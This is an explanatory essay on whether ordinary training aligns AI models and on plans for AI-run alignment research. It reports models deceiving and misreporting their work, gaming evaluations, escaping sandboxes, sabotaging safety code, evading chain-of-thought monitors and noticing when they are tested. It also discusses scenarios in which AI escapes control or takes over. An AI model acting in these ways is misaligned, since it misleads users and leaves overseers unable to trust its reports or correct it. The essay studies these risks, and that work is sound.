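Anthropic can publish good values for its models, but the models have to acquire them through training. Alignment by default is the claim that ordinary training will instill such values well enough without a special solution. In ordinary training, a model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human text (pre-training), and developers then reward it for good answers and completed tasks (reinforcement learning). Most people who expect alignment by default think developers still need to apply the usual methods with reasonable care, but don't need a breakthrough.

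### Why it might work

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the idea in *Alignment By Default* in 2020. A system that learns to predict photographs will form something like the concept of a tree without anyone defining it, because the concept helps summarise what is in the pictures. For the same reason, a system that predicts human behaviour may form a concept of what people value. Developers would then only need to connect the system's behaviour to that existing concept, which should take far fewer examples than teaching it from scratch.

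Wentworth gave ordinary training about a 10 per cent chance of producing safe systems. Developers have to train systems on people's judgements of what is good, and those judgements are sometimes wrong. A system that learns to predict them, including the mistakes, will aim at approval, and may hide a bug from a reviewer instead of fixing it.

Language models have since learned human concepts at least as well as Wentworth hoped. It is harder to tell whether training makes them aim for what is good or for what gets approval, because the two coincide in most of the cases that developers check. They differed in November 2025, when a user asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it couldn't read, and it invented quotations that suited the user's purpose. Optimists see this as an ordinary hallucination, since invented text tends to resemble whatever was requested. They may be right,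 but a system that aims for approval would also have invented the quotations.

Much apparent misbehaviour looks like a wrong guess about what people want. In a test by Apollo Research, a model managing a share portfolio received an illegal tip about a merger, along with messages about how much the firm was counting on the model, and it bought the shares. The model almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when its instructions encouraged them. An eager junior employee might behave the same way, and better instructions can fix the problem, at least in cases that somebody has foreseen.

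Developers also have commercial reasons to fix bad behaviour. Unlike factory smoke, which mostly harms strangers, an assistant that deletes the wrong files does much of its harm to a paying customer. Developers can also make fixes quickly. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), where most tasks were impossible without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

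But companies with similar commercial motives get very different results. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in an evaluation to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent. If ordinary training were enough to produce good behaviour, the gap should be much smaller. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of the earlier GPT-6 Astra to deliberate changes, from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Calling good behaviour the "default" is therefore slightly misleading. The evidence favours the weaker claim that developers who work hard at it can use known methods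 to get good behaviour in the situations they test.

### The basin of attraction

Even hard work leaves some error, so optimists need a reason to think that small errors will shrink. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave one in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. A corrigible AI helps people notice and correct its faults. Christiano argued that an AI which roughly wants what its makers want will also want them to be able to fix its remaining faults. Similarly, a bookkeeper who has misunderstood a tax rule but wants the accounts to be right will welcome an auditor, and each audit will reduce the error. An embezzler will not welcome one. On this argument, an AI that starts close enough to full alignment would move closer, and the range of starting points from which this happens is called a basin of attraction.

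A simple formula shows how much depends on whether errors shrink or grow. Let e(n) be the alignment error of generation n, where 0 is a perfect match with the makers' intentions and 1 is no match at all. Each generation helps to train the next, so

e(n+1) = k·e(n) + c

Here k is the factor by which inherited error shrinks or grows, and c is the fresh error that each round of training adds.

Suppose that k = 0.8 and c = 0.02. Each generation then removes a fifth of the error it inherits and adds 0.02, so the error settles at 0.02 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.10, where the two amounts are equal. An initial error of 0.50 falls to 0.42, then 0.36, and is about 0.14 after ten generations. With k = 1.2 and the same c, an initial error of only 0.05 grows to 0.08, then 0.12, and is about 0.83 after ten generations. Even a perfect first generation would lead to an error of about 0.52, because later generations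 amplify each new error.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured k and there is no agreed scale for the error. The formula also simplifies the idea. With k fixed at 0.8, the error shrinks from any starting point, but a basin has an edge, so k has to depend on the error. It might be 0.8 for an AI that cares what people want and 1.2 for one that cares little and protects its own goals when it helps to train a successor. If k changes at an error of 0.30, a system that starts at 0.28 ends up near 0.10, while one that starts at 0.32 gets steadily worse.

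Roger Dearnaley tries to find out where the edge lies in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*. He accepts the orthogonality thesis but thinks it tells us little about the AI systems people will actually build, because engineers try to give their machines goals close to their own. He lists three things an AI needs in order to move towards full alignment:

- It must be willing to change its goals, and must not judge a replacement by its present ones as the paperclip maximiser does.
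- It must understand that people want it to be aligned, and care about that.
- Its changes must bring it closer to alignment overall. Dearnaley compares this to a large and difficult scientific research project, which the AI and people have to carry out together.

Dearnaley says that an AI must already be approximately aligned to care about what people want. The basin of attraction can therefore improve alignment only in an AI that starts out approximately aligned.

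He also offers an argument that might persuade a capable AI to accept correction. A made thing gets its purpose from its maker. A beaver's dam, for example, gets its purpose from the beaver, and if it has a hole, it ought to be repaired. An AI is also a made thing, so its purpose is whatever its makers intended, or should have intended if they made a mistake. This is a reasonable account of the word "purpose", but an AI could accept every step and still not be motivated to accept correction, just as the paperclip maximiser can accept a moral argument and go on making paperclips.

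Dearnaley points out a further difficulty, which also counts against Wentworth's hope. A model trained on human text will tend to think like a human, and evolution made humans self-interested. In learning from that text what people value, the model also learns to value its own survival and independence. Dearnaley wants developers to emphasise in training that self-interest suits evolved creatures and not the things those creatures make. This is a sensible precaution, but people who rely on ordinary training would have to add it on purpose.

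### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways, suggest how a small error might grow. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, the worst-affected model gave misaligned answers up to half the time.

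Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had requested it for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what the examples implied about the assistant, which was deceiving its user in one set and helping a teacher in the other. The model seems to have learned from the examples what kind of character it was playing.

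Ordinary training can have a similar effect without anyone choosing bad examples. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks the company uses in training and, as it did, began to misbehave elsewhere. In one test it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

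These results partly support the optimists, because they suggest that models have a general concept of good conduct and tend to move towards or away from it as a whole, which is roughly what Wentworth's argument requires. Repair can also take little data. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples largely restored a model that bad ones had spoiled. But both repairs depended on knowing that something had gone wrong. Developers could easily miss a few thousand flawed examples, which are a tiny part of what a large model learns from, and they would then have no reason to attempt a repair.

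### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports on the model's abilities and risks, rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found attempts to get round network restrictions or safety filters in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it checked. In these cases the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own. The rate is small but could still mean nearly a hundred attempts in a million responses.

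By 1 September Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had risen to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of them. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that this model had the best score to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated situations. The model was also much less likely than its recent predecessors to overstep its limits or do things that are hard to reverse. But in tests as a software agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less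 often than any other model in the comparison.

The behaviour scores improved over the summer while the risk rating got worse. The two can diverge because risk also depends on how much harm a model could do, which optimists overlook if they point only to the falling rate of misbehaviour. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of an earlier system card, reports that Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as large.

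The rating also rests on the models' limited abilities, as well as their good behaviour. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The second reason would no longer hold if the models became very good at acting covertly, even if their values stayed the same.

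Some of this support has already weakened. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card for Anthropic's newer model, which keeps the "low" rating. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was better at covert action, though not by enough to overturn its argument, and that the model's greater ability weakened part of the case against unnoticed misalignment. It judged the remaining evidence more than sufficient. Thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating but worries about revising the last assessment for each new model, because after many small changes Anthropic could still be relying on an argument that is no longer convincing.

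OpenAI had a clearer setback in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned October release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI's tests had found more deception than in the previous model. In some tests Astra inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that Astra did worse on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not identify publicly.

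Optimists can point out that the tests caught the problem and that the company gave up a valuable product because of it, which is the commercial and professional pressure they rely on. But ordinary training had still produced a model that was more capable and worse behaved than its predecessor, at a company trying to prevent this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a likely reason. The model had improved at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it was hard to balance staying within permitted limits against pushing through obstacles. Customers want both, since an assistant that stops at the first obstacle is nearly useless and one that never stops will eventually break a limit it was meant to respect.

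OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI therefore stopped the decline without improving much on its earlier results.

### From present models to superintelligence

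This evidence all comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and some of the reasons for their good behaviour may not last. One is that human text makes up a large share of their training. Predicting text teaches a model how people think, but when developers reward it for completing long tasks, they reward whatever gets the task done. As developers do more of this training, human concepts may have less influence on the model's goals. Optimists answer that developers have already greatly increased this kind of training, and that models have become better at following intentions. The sandbox results support this view, but GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it, because its persistence at long tasks and its disregard for limits increased together.

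Present models are also too weak to take over, so their failure to try is poor evidence of what a stronger model would do. Optimists have had a good reply. Many models write out their reasoning before they act (their chain of thought) and are not skilled enough to hide a plot in it. People who read this reasoning find some cheating but no plans to take over, and optimists ask why such plans should suddenly appear in the next model.

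That reply weakens as the reasoning becomes a less reliable guide. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that does better on alignment tests while possibly becoming harder to monitor through its chain of thought. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. Thezvi thinks monitors could for now still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, but expects the method to lose most of its value where it matters. Finding no plots in the newest models' reasoning is therefore less reassuring than it was a year earlier, though this evidence doesn't show that the models are hiding any.

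Models are also getting better at noticing tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 5 per cent of real tasks, recognises four tests out of five, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers would measure a rate of 1 per cent. If the next version recognised nineteen tests out of twenty, they would measure 0.25 per cent and might report a fourfold improvement, although the rate in real use was still 5 per cent.

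A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it. Optimists can also point to records of real work, such as the very low rate that Anthropic found for Opus 5. These records are probably their best evidence, because the model has less reason to think the situation is staged. But ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to seize anything important, so the records provide good evidence about common cases and little about the rare ones that people worry about most.

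Optimists also expect, as Agar does, that change will be gradual enough for developers to correct errors while they are small. The formula gives a rough idea of how much time developers might have. Suppose the error has settled at 0.10 and a new ability then raises k from 0.8 to 1.2. The error would be 0.14 in the next generation, which is easy to mistake for noise, and about 0.40 after five generations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists the possibility that abilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale among the limits of its assessment. A sudden change would leave developers less time than in this example.

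Correcting a failure afterward also requires that people survive it and stay in charge, which would stop being true at the first critical try. Until then, optimists count on bootstrapping, in which each aligned model helps align the next. Someone still has to measure the error in each generation, and AI models would do more of that work as the systems become harder for people to read and test.

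## Using AI to do alignment research: the plan and the results so far

The leading AI companies plan to start bootstrapping with an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment research. If the plan works, people will only have to align the first automated researcher, which would be about as capable as they are, rather than align a superintelligence directly.

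### Where the plan came from

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in 2022. He reasoned that people can solve only a tiny share of all problems, and that alignment might not be one they can solve completely. But they might manage the smaller task of building an AI aligned well enough to help with the research. He called this a minimal viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product that customers can use.

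Leike was optimistic mainly because judging an idea is often easier than having it. A researcher might recognise the best of a million proposals as good even if they would never have thought of it, though someone would first have to sort through them all. He also thought the AI could be useful without being fully aligned. It wouldn't need access to the open internet, and it could even withhold some of its knowledge as long as it sometimes told people something helpful. Critics doubt that people could judge an AI's proposals, but Leike replied that people would then also struggle to recognise a correct solution from a human colleague. This reply is fair, but it is weaker if the AI is scheming, because a human colleague seldom has a reason to make a bad solution look good.

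In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and company co-founder Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level" automated researcher, run it on a vast scale and use it to align superintelligence step by step. To check that the first automated researcher was aligned, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious processes inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

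The team collapsed before its four years were up, but work on the plan continued. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, and that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that the companies fear people will otherwise be "left in the dust".

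### One turn of the cycle

Call the automated researcher now in use agent N. One turn of the cycle then goes like this:

1. Many copies of agent N work with people on how to align agent N+1, which will be somewhat more capable. They propose training methods, try them on smaller models and look for ways in which they fail.
2. The developers train agent N+1 with the best of these methods.
3. Agent N and the people assess the new agent. From all the evidence they estimate how likely it is to be safe (an overall safety assessment).
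4. If the estimate is good enough, agent N+1 takes over as the researcher and the cycle starts again. If not, they go back to the first step.

The plan is attractive because the assessor is never much less capable than the AI it assesses. But people have to align the first agent without help from any AI they can already trust, and every later turn has to succeed too. Suppose each turn has a 95 per cent chance of producing either an aligned agent or a visible failure, which the developers can fix by repeating the turn. If the turns are independent, the chance of getting through ten of them without a hidden failure is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. With 99 per cent for each turn, it is about 90 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and the turns may get harder as the agents become more capable than the people who help to check them.

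People can stay involved in automated alignment research for a long time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes using automated researchers from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer do anything that matters for the safety or quality of the research. Before that point, the agents could keep working while people check results as they come in and step in only when they find a problem. This is fast as long as the checks are quick and problems are rare. If people had to approve each result before the next experiment could begin, the research would go at human speed, and most of the reason for automating it would disappear.

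### Why build the researcher first

Carlsmith compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. On the first, people work out by themselves how to build it. On the second, they start by building AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that if the first path is possible, so is the second, because building this AI is "at least no harder" than building an aligned superintelligence.

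This follows almost directly from his definition. An aligned superintelligence would do alignment research safely and better than any human expert, so anyone who built one would have built an automated researcher of the kind he describes.

However, this argument only compares the difficulty of two tasks. If people cannot align a superintelligence, they may also be unable to align an automated researcher, even if that task is no harder. Carlsmith's more important claim is that the automated researcher is *much* easier to build, so this approach might work even if people could not align a superintelligence directly. This is plausible, since people can understand research at their own level, but he accepts that others dispute it.

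If neither path works, people could decide never to build a superintelligence, or look for ways to enhance human researchers, for instance by running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Such a copy might have human values from the start. Carlsmith thinks automated research would be useful even then, because it could produce evidence that the situation is this bad.

He also has a partial answer to Bostrom's worry that AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful for this work. An AI that could escape human control would probably also be capable of first-rate alignment research, since it would eventually have to solve alignment for its own successors. So somebody would probably have a capable enough AI researcher for at least some time before control was lost. It would still be difficult to get the AI to do the work safely, and that period might be short.

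In Carlsmith's picture, time is short because one feedback loop has to keep up with another. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely speeds up their work on handling the next systems. Suppose a new generation appears every year and needs nine months of safety work. If AI cuts the time between generations to three months while people still do all the safety work, they have a third of the time they need. If AI also makes the safety work four times faster, the work takes a little over two months and they finish in time.

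Carlsmith calls the first case a recipe for disaster unless companies hold back a great deal. He wants them to hold back in the second case as well, because even a good automated researcher needs time. The two loops are also hard to separate. Leike noted in 2022 that most of the daily work in alignment research resembles other machine learning research, so a system that can speed up alignment research can probably speed up the other kind too.

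### Experiments, concepts and engineering

How well the safety loop runs depends on what kind of work AI can take over. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published in November by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. If a model sometimes lies, an agent doing empirical research runs experiments to find out which training methods lower the model's score on a test for lying. In conceptual research, the agent considers what should count as a lie and whether the test measures it. In direct alignment work, the agent makes that particular model more honest, perhaps by removing training examples that reward deceit.

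Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over empirical alignment research first, because this work requires nearly the same abilities as other AI research, which companies are already automating as fast as they can. He therefore doesn't think automating it needs extra effort. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. He counts test design as conceptual research, although today the people who design the tests usually also run the experiments.

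He thinks the alignment problem would be approximately solved if AI could do conceptual research well, since AI could then prepare the other kinds of work too. Direct alignment work alone might in principle be enough. He imagines an AI that takes part in its own training and reflects on each change because it wants to become better aligned. But it would have to start out aligned enough for this process to lead to good alignment, and people would struggle to be confident that it had. With each new generation, developers would have to ask whether their luck had run out and the old methods no longer worked.

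Carlsmith makes a similar distinction and is more hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. He proposes automating a huge amount of this research and using it to improve the ways of judging the rest, for example by studying how models behave on tasks where nobody can check their answers. He admits that nobody knows how far this can go. He says it seems hard to give untrained online workers enough AI help to judge new work in string theory, and that alignment researchers might one day be in a similar position. Philosophy and forecasting also have a much weaker record of settling questions than physics or biology.

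The order in which AI takes over these kinds of work also matters. If agents become very good at raising scores on alignment tests before those tests are good, they might produce models that score well but are badly aligned. Cotton-Barratt points out that developers could then do better by following the training process they think is best, even where it gives lower scores.

### Research with a score to beat

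The best results so far come from problems where a computer can score every attempt. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported on one such problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem, which bears directly on bootstrapping, is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI more capable than they are.

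In the main task, a model has to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The weak model labels the training examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. Wen and colleagues measured the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the best possible score is 80 per cent. A student that is right 70 per cent of the time has recovered half the gap between them, so its PGR is 0.5.

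Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. In the example, these scores correspond to a student being right 64.6 per cent and 79.4 per cent of the time. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum, at a cost of about $18,000. They did best when each began from a different vague suggestion, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

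Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' methods did not always work outside the setting where they were developed. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, two subjects the researchers had kept for testing. The programming score was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming performance worse. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system, the gain was only half a point and could have been due to chance. Wen and colleagues tried only one method there and suspect that they adapted it poorly. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they start with.

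The agents also cheated, in ways nobody on the team had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Others worked out hidden labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

The comparison favored the agents, because two people spent a week adjusting old methods while nine agents had 800 hours to invent new ones. A more serious limit is that a server held the correct labels and could score every attempt, which nobody could do for a superintelligence whose answers people can't check. Unlike a scheming AI, the student also had no reason to mislead its teacher. Anthropic says the problem was unusually well suited to automation and that the agents are not general-purpose alignment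 scientists. It hopes that better methods of this kind will help train agents on vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. Bootstrapping depends on that step, which nobody has yet shown to work.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved from a stand-in problem to ten faults that real models have, including deception, flattery, power seeking, leaks of private information and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

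Chen and colleagues made the score hard to fake. They multiplied the test scores together, so a method that did very well on two tests but brought no improvement on a third scored zero overall. They rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general tasks, and they barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour. For each fault, they also kept one test hidden from the agents.

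Anthropic reports that, on each of the ten faults, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For every fault, the leading method also improved the model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped in nearly every comparison made using Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to optimise for, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so these results depended on people having collected several good tests for each fault.

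For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. But the comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts while the humans had to submit their ideas untested. Part of the agents' lead was also due to chance, since the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

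Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

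A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, for cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it had built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents writing their intentions into their reasoning, so the true number may be higher. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

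One trial came closest to a real turn of the cycle because a weaker AI worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after its full training. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

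This result is encouraging for bootstrapping, but only in small steps, because the two models score almost the same (156 and 158) on the index of ability that Chen and colleagues used. The trial also doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace Anthropic's own alignment training. Sonnet 5 optimised to reduce the same ten faults, with the same auditing tool, that the researchers then used for the comparison. A released model also has to behave well in situations outside that list.

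Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive much more training on other tasks, and there is reason to worry that it might not. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that a model with generally good patterns of thought can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to suit difficult objectives if developers train it hard to achieve them. He thinks recent security incidents with another company's model probably showed this happening.

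The method is also limited because agents can't raise a score that nobody has defined. Some faults may be too new or too rare in today's models for anyone to have written a test, yet still be dangerous in a stronger model. Others may appear only in work that lasts for days, which limits how many attempts an agent can make. In two days, it can make almost a hundred attempts that take half an hour each, but only one that takes the full two days. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than ability, where feedback is easier to get. They also warn that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to check. A paper from the UK AI Security Institute argues that an agent's errors can go unnoticed in such research.

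### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8, which beat the human proposals on every fault they covered, did badly when it had to judge its own progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers then asked the papers' original authors to review what the agents wrote.

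The agents did all the engineering except for one software fault that a human had to fix. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. This was better than most of the team's collaborators had predicted. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

Most of the problems came from poor judgement. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had started from, but dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried a few ways of using signals from inside the model and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this a kind of "proof by example". Both agents finished with more than half their running budget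 unused.

The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later found. A good researcher might have started again. The agents instead added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

The AI reviewer may matter more for bootstrapping than the papers do. If it could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgments as the missing score for training agents. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it has this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

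Two papers are a very small sample, and only the one on personas is close to alignment research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models may do better. The software around the agents was probably not the main problem, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it worked on one of the questions with OpenAI's own tools. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, however. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, perhaps partly because they had no single score to maximize.

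Optimists have two replies to such failures. Anthropic suggests that agents may compensate for poor judgement by trying a very large number of ideas. This is a good reply where a quick test can pick out the successes, as in the experiments on the ten faults, but a thousand weak papers would only give reviewers more to read. Leike (2026) says in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions of taste take up very little of an alignment researcher's time, so automating the engineering would already help enormously. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 for engineering and ten for judgement. If AI makes the engineering 20 times faster, the project takes 14.5 days. That is a large gain, but the project will always take at least ten days unless something also speeds up the judgement.

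### How ready the companies think they are

Leike was more optimistic in January 2026 than he had ever been. He wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight", since Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the reading of test transcripts. He also thinks the final step is easier than it sounds, because researchers only have to align a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than a superintelligence. They should be able to read and understand what that model does because alignment research is their own field.

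But Leike also wrote that researchers were still working on "easy mode", because no model was yet truly superhuman. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and had made little progress. Alignment research is itself such a task. To address this, he proposes making more of it measurable, training models on examples of good research taste, and having agents repeat their most interesting results many times. Repetition would expose results that came from chance, but not those that came from a mistaken assumption.

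Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, was much gloomier in September, just after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the industry was racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself. Singh quotes Hubinger's response in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everybody within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said that Anthropic was trying its best, but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it.

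Hubinger and Leike disagree less than their tones suggest, since Leike also calls the hard part unsolved. Building an automated researcher and asking it for the solution is a way to look for a method people don't yet have. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the researcher is to succeed and whether people could recognise its success.

Pachocki had written a few days earlier that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes companies will often slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, but he also wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. He wants both because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, and he thinks people are unlikely to find one soon without more powerful AI. But OpenAI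 would then need a powerful AI's help to find out whether it can trust powerful AI. Until it has such a theory, it must rely on tests and on reading models' reasoning, and Pachocki says reading their reasoning is becoming less dependable.

Even a trustworthy automated researcher would do little for alignment if companies gave it other work. The writer Michael Dickens doubts that they would give it enough alignment research. He points out that most researchers at AI companies now work on making AI more capable. If it will make sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, he argues, it should make sense to put most of the human staff on it now. Companies say they can't do this because of their competitors. Dickens expects them to say the same when they have human-level AI, because the next company will be only a few months behind.

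A company could answer that present systems are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when they become dangerous. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies were already more careful. A better answer is that the share of resources spent on alignment may not need to change. If a company keeps that share at 5 per cent while AI makes each researcher ten times as productive, it gets ten times as much alignment research. But it also gets ten times as much capabilities research, so a constant share is enough only if the extra labour can keep up with any increase in the difficulty of alignment.

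Pachocki's essay gives some support to both sides. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but doesn't prioritize this because automated alignment research and self-improving AI are more urgent. He doesn't think the field should greatly speed up AI research, especially in the short term. OpenAI is nevertheless directing its research towards self-improving AI because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

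## How AI-run alignment research could fail without anyone noticing

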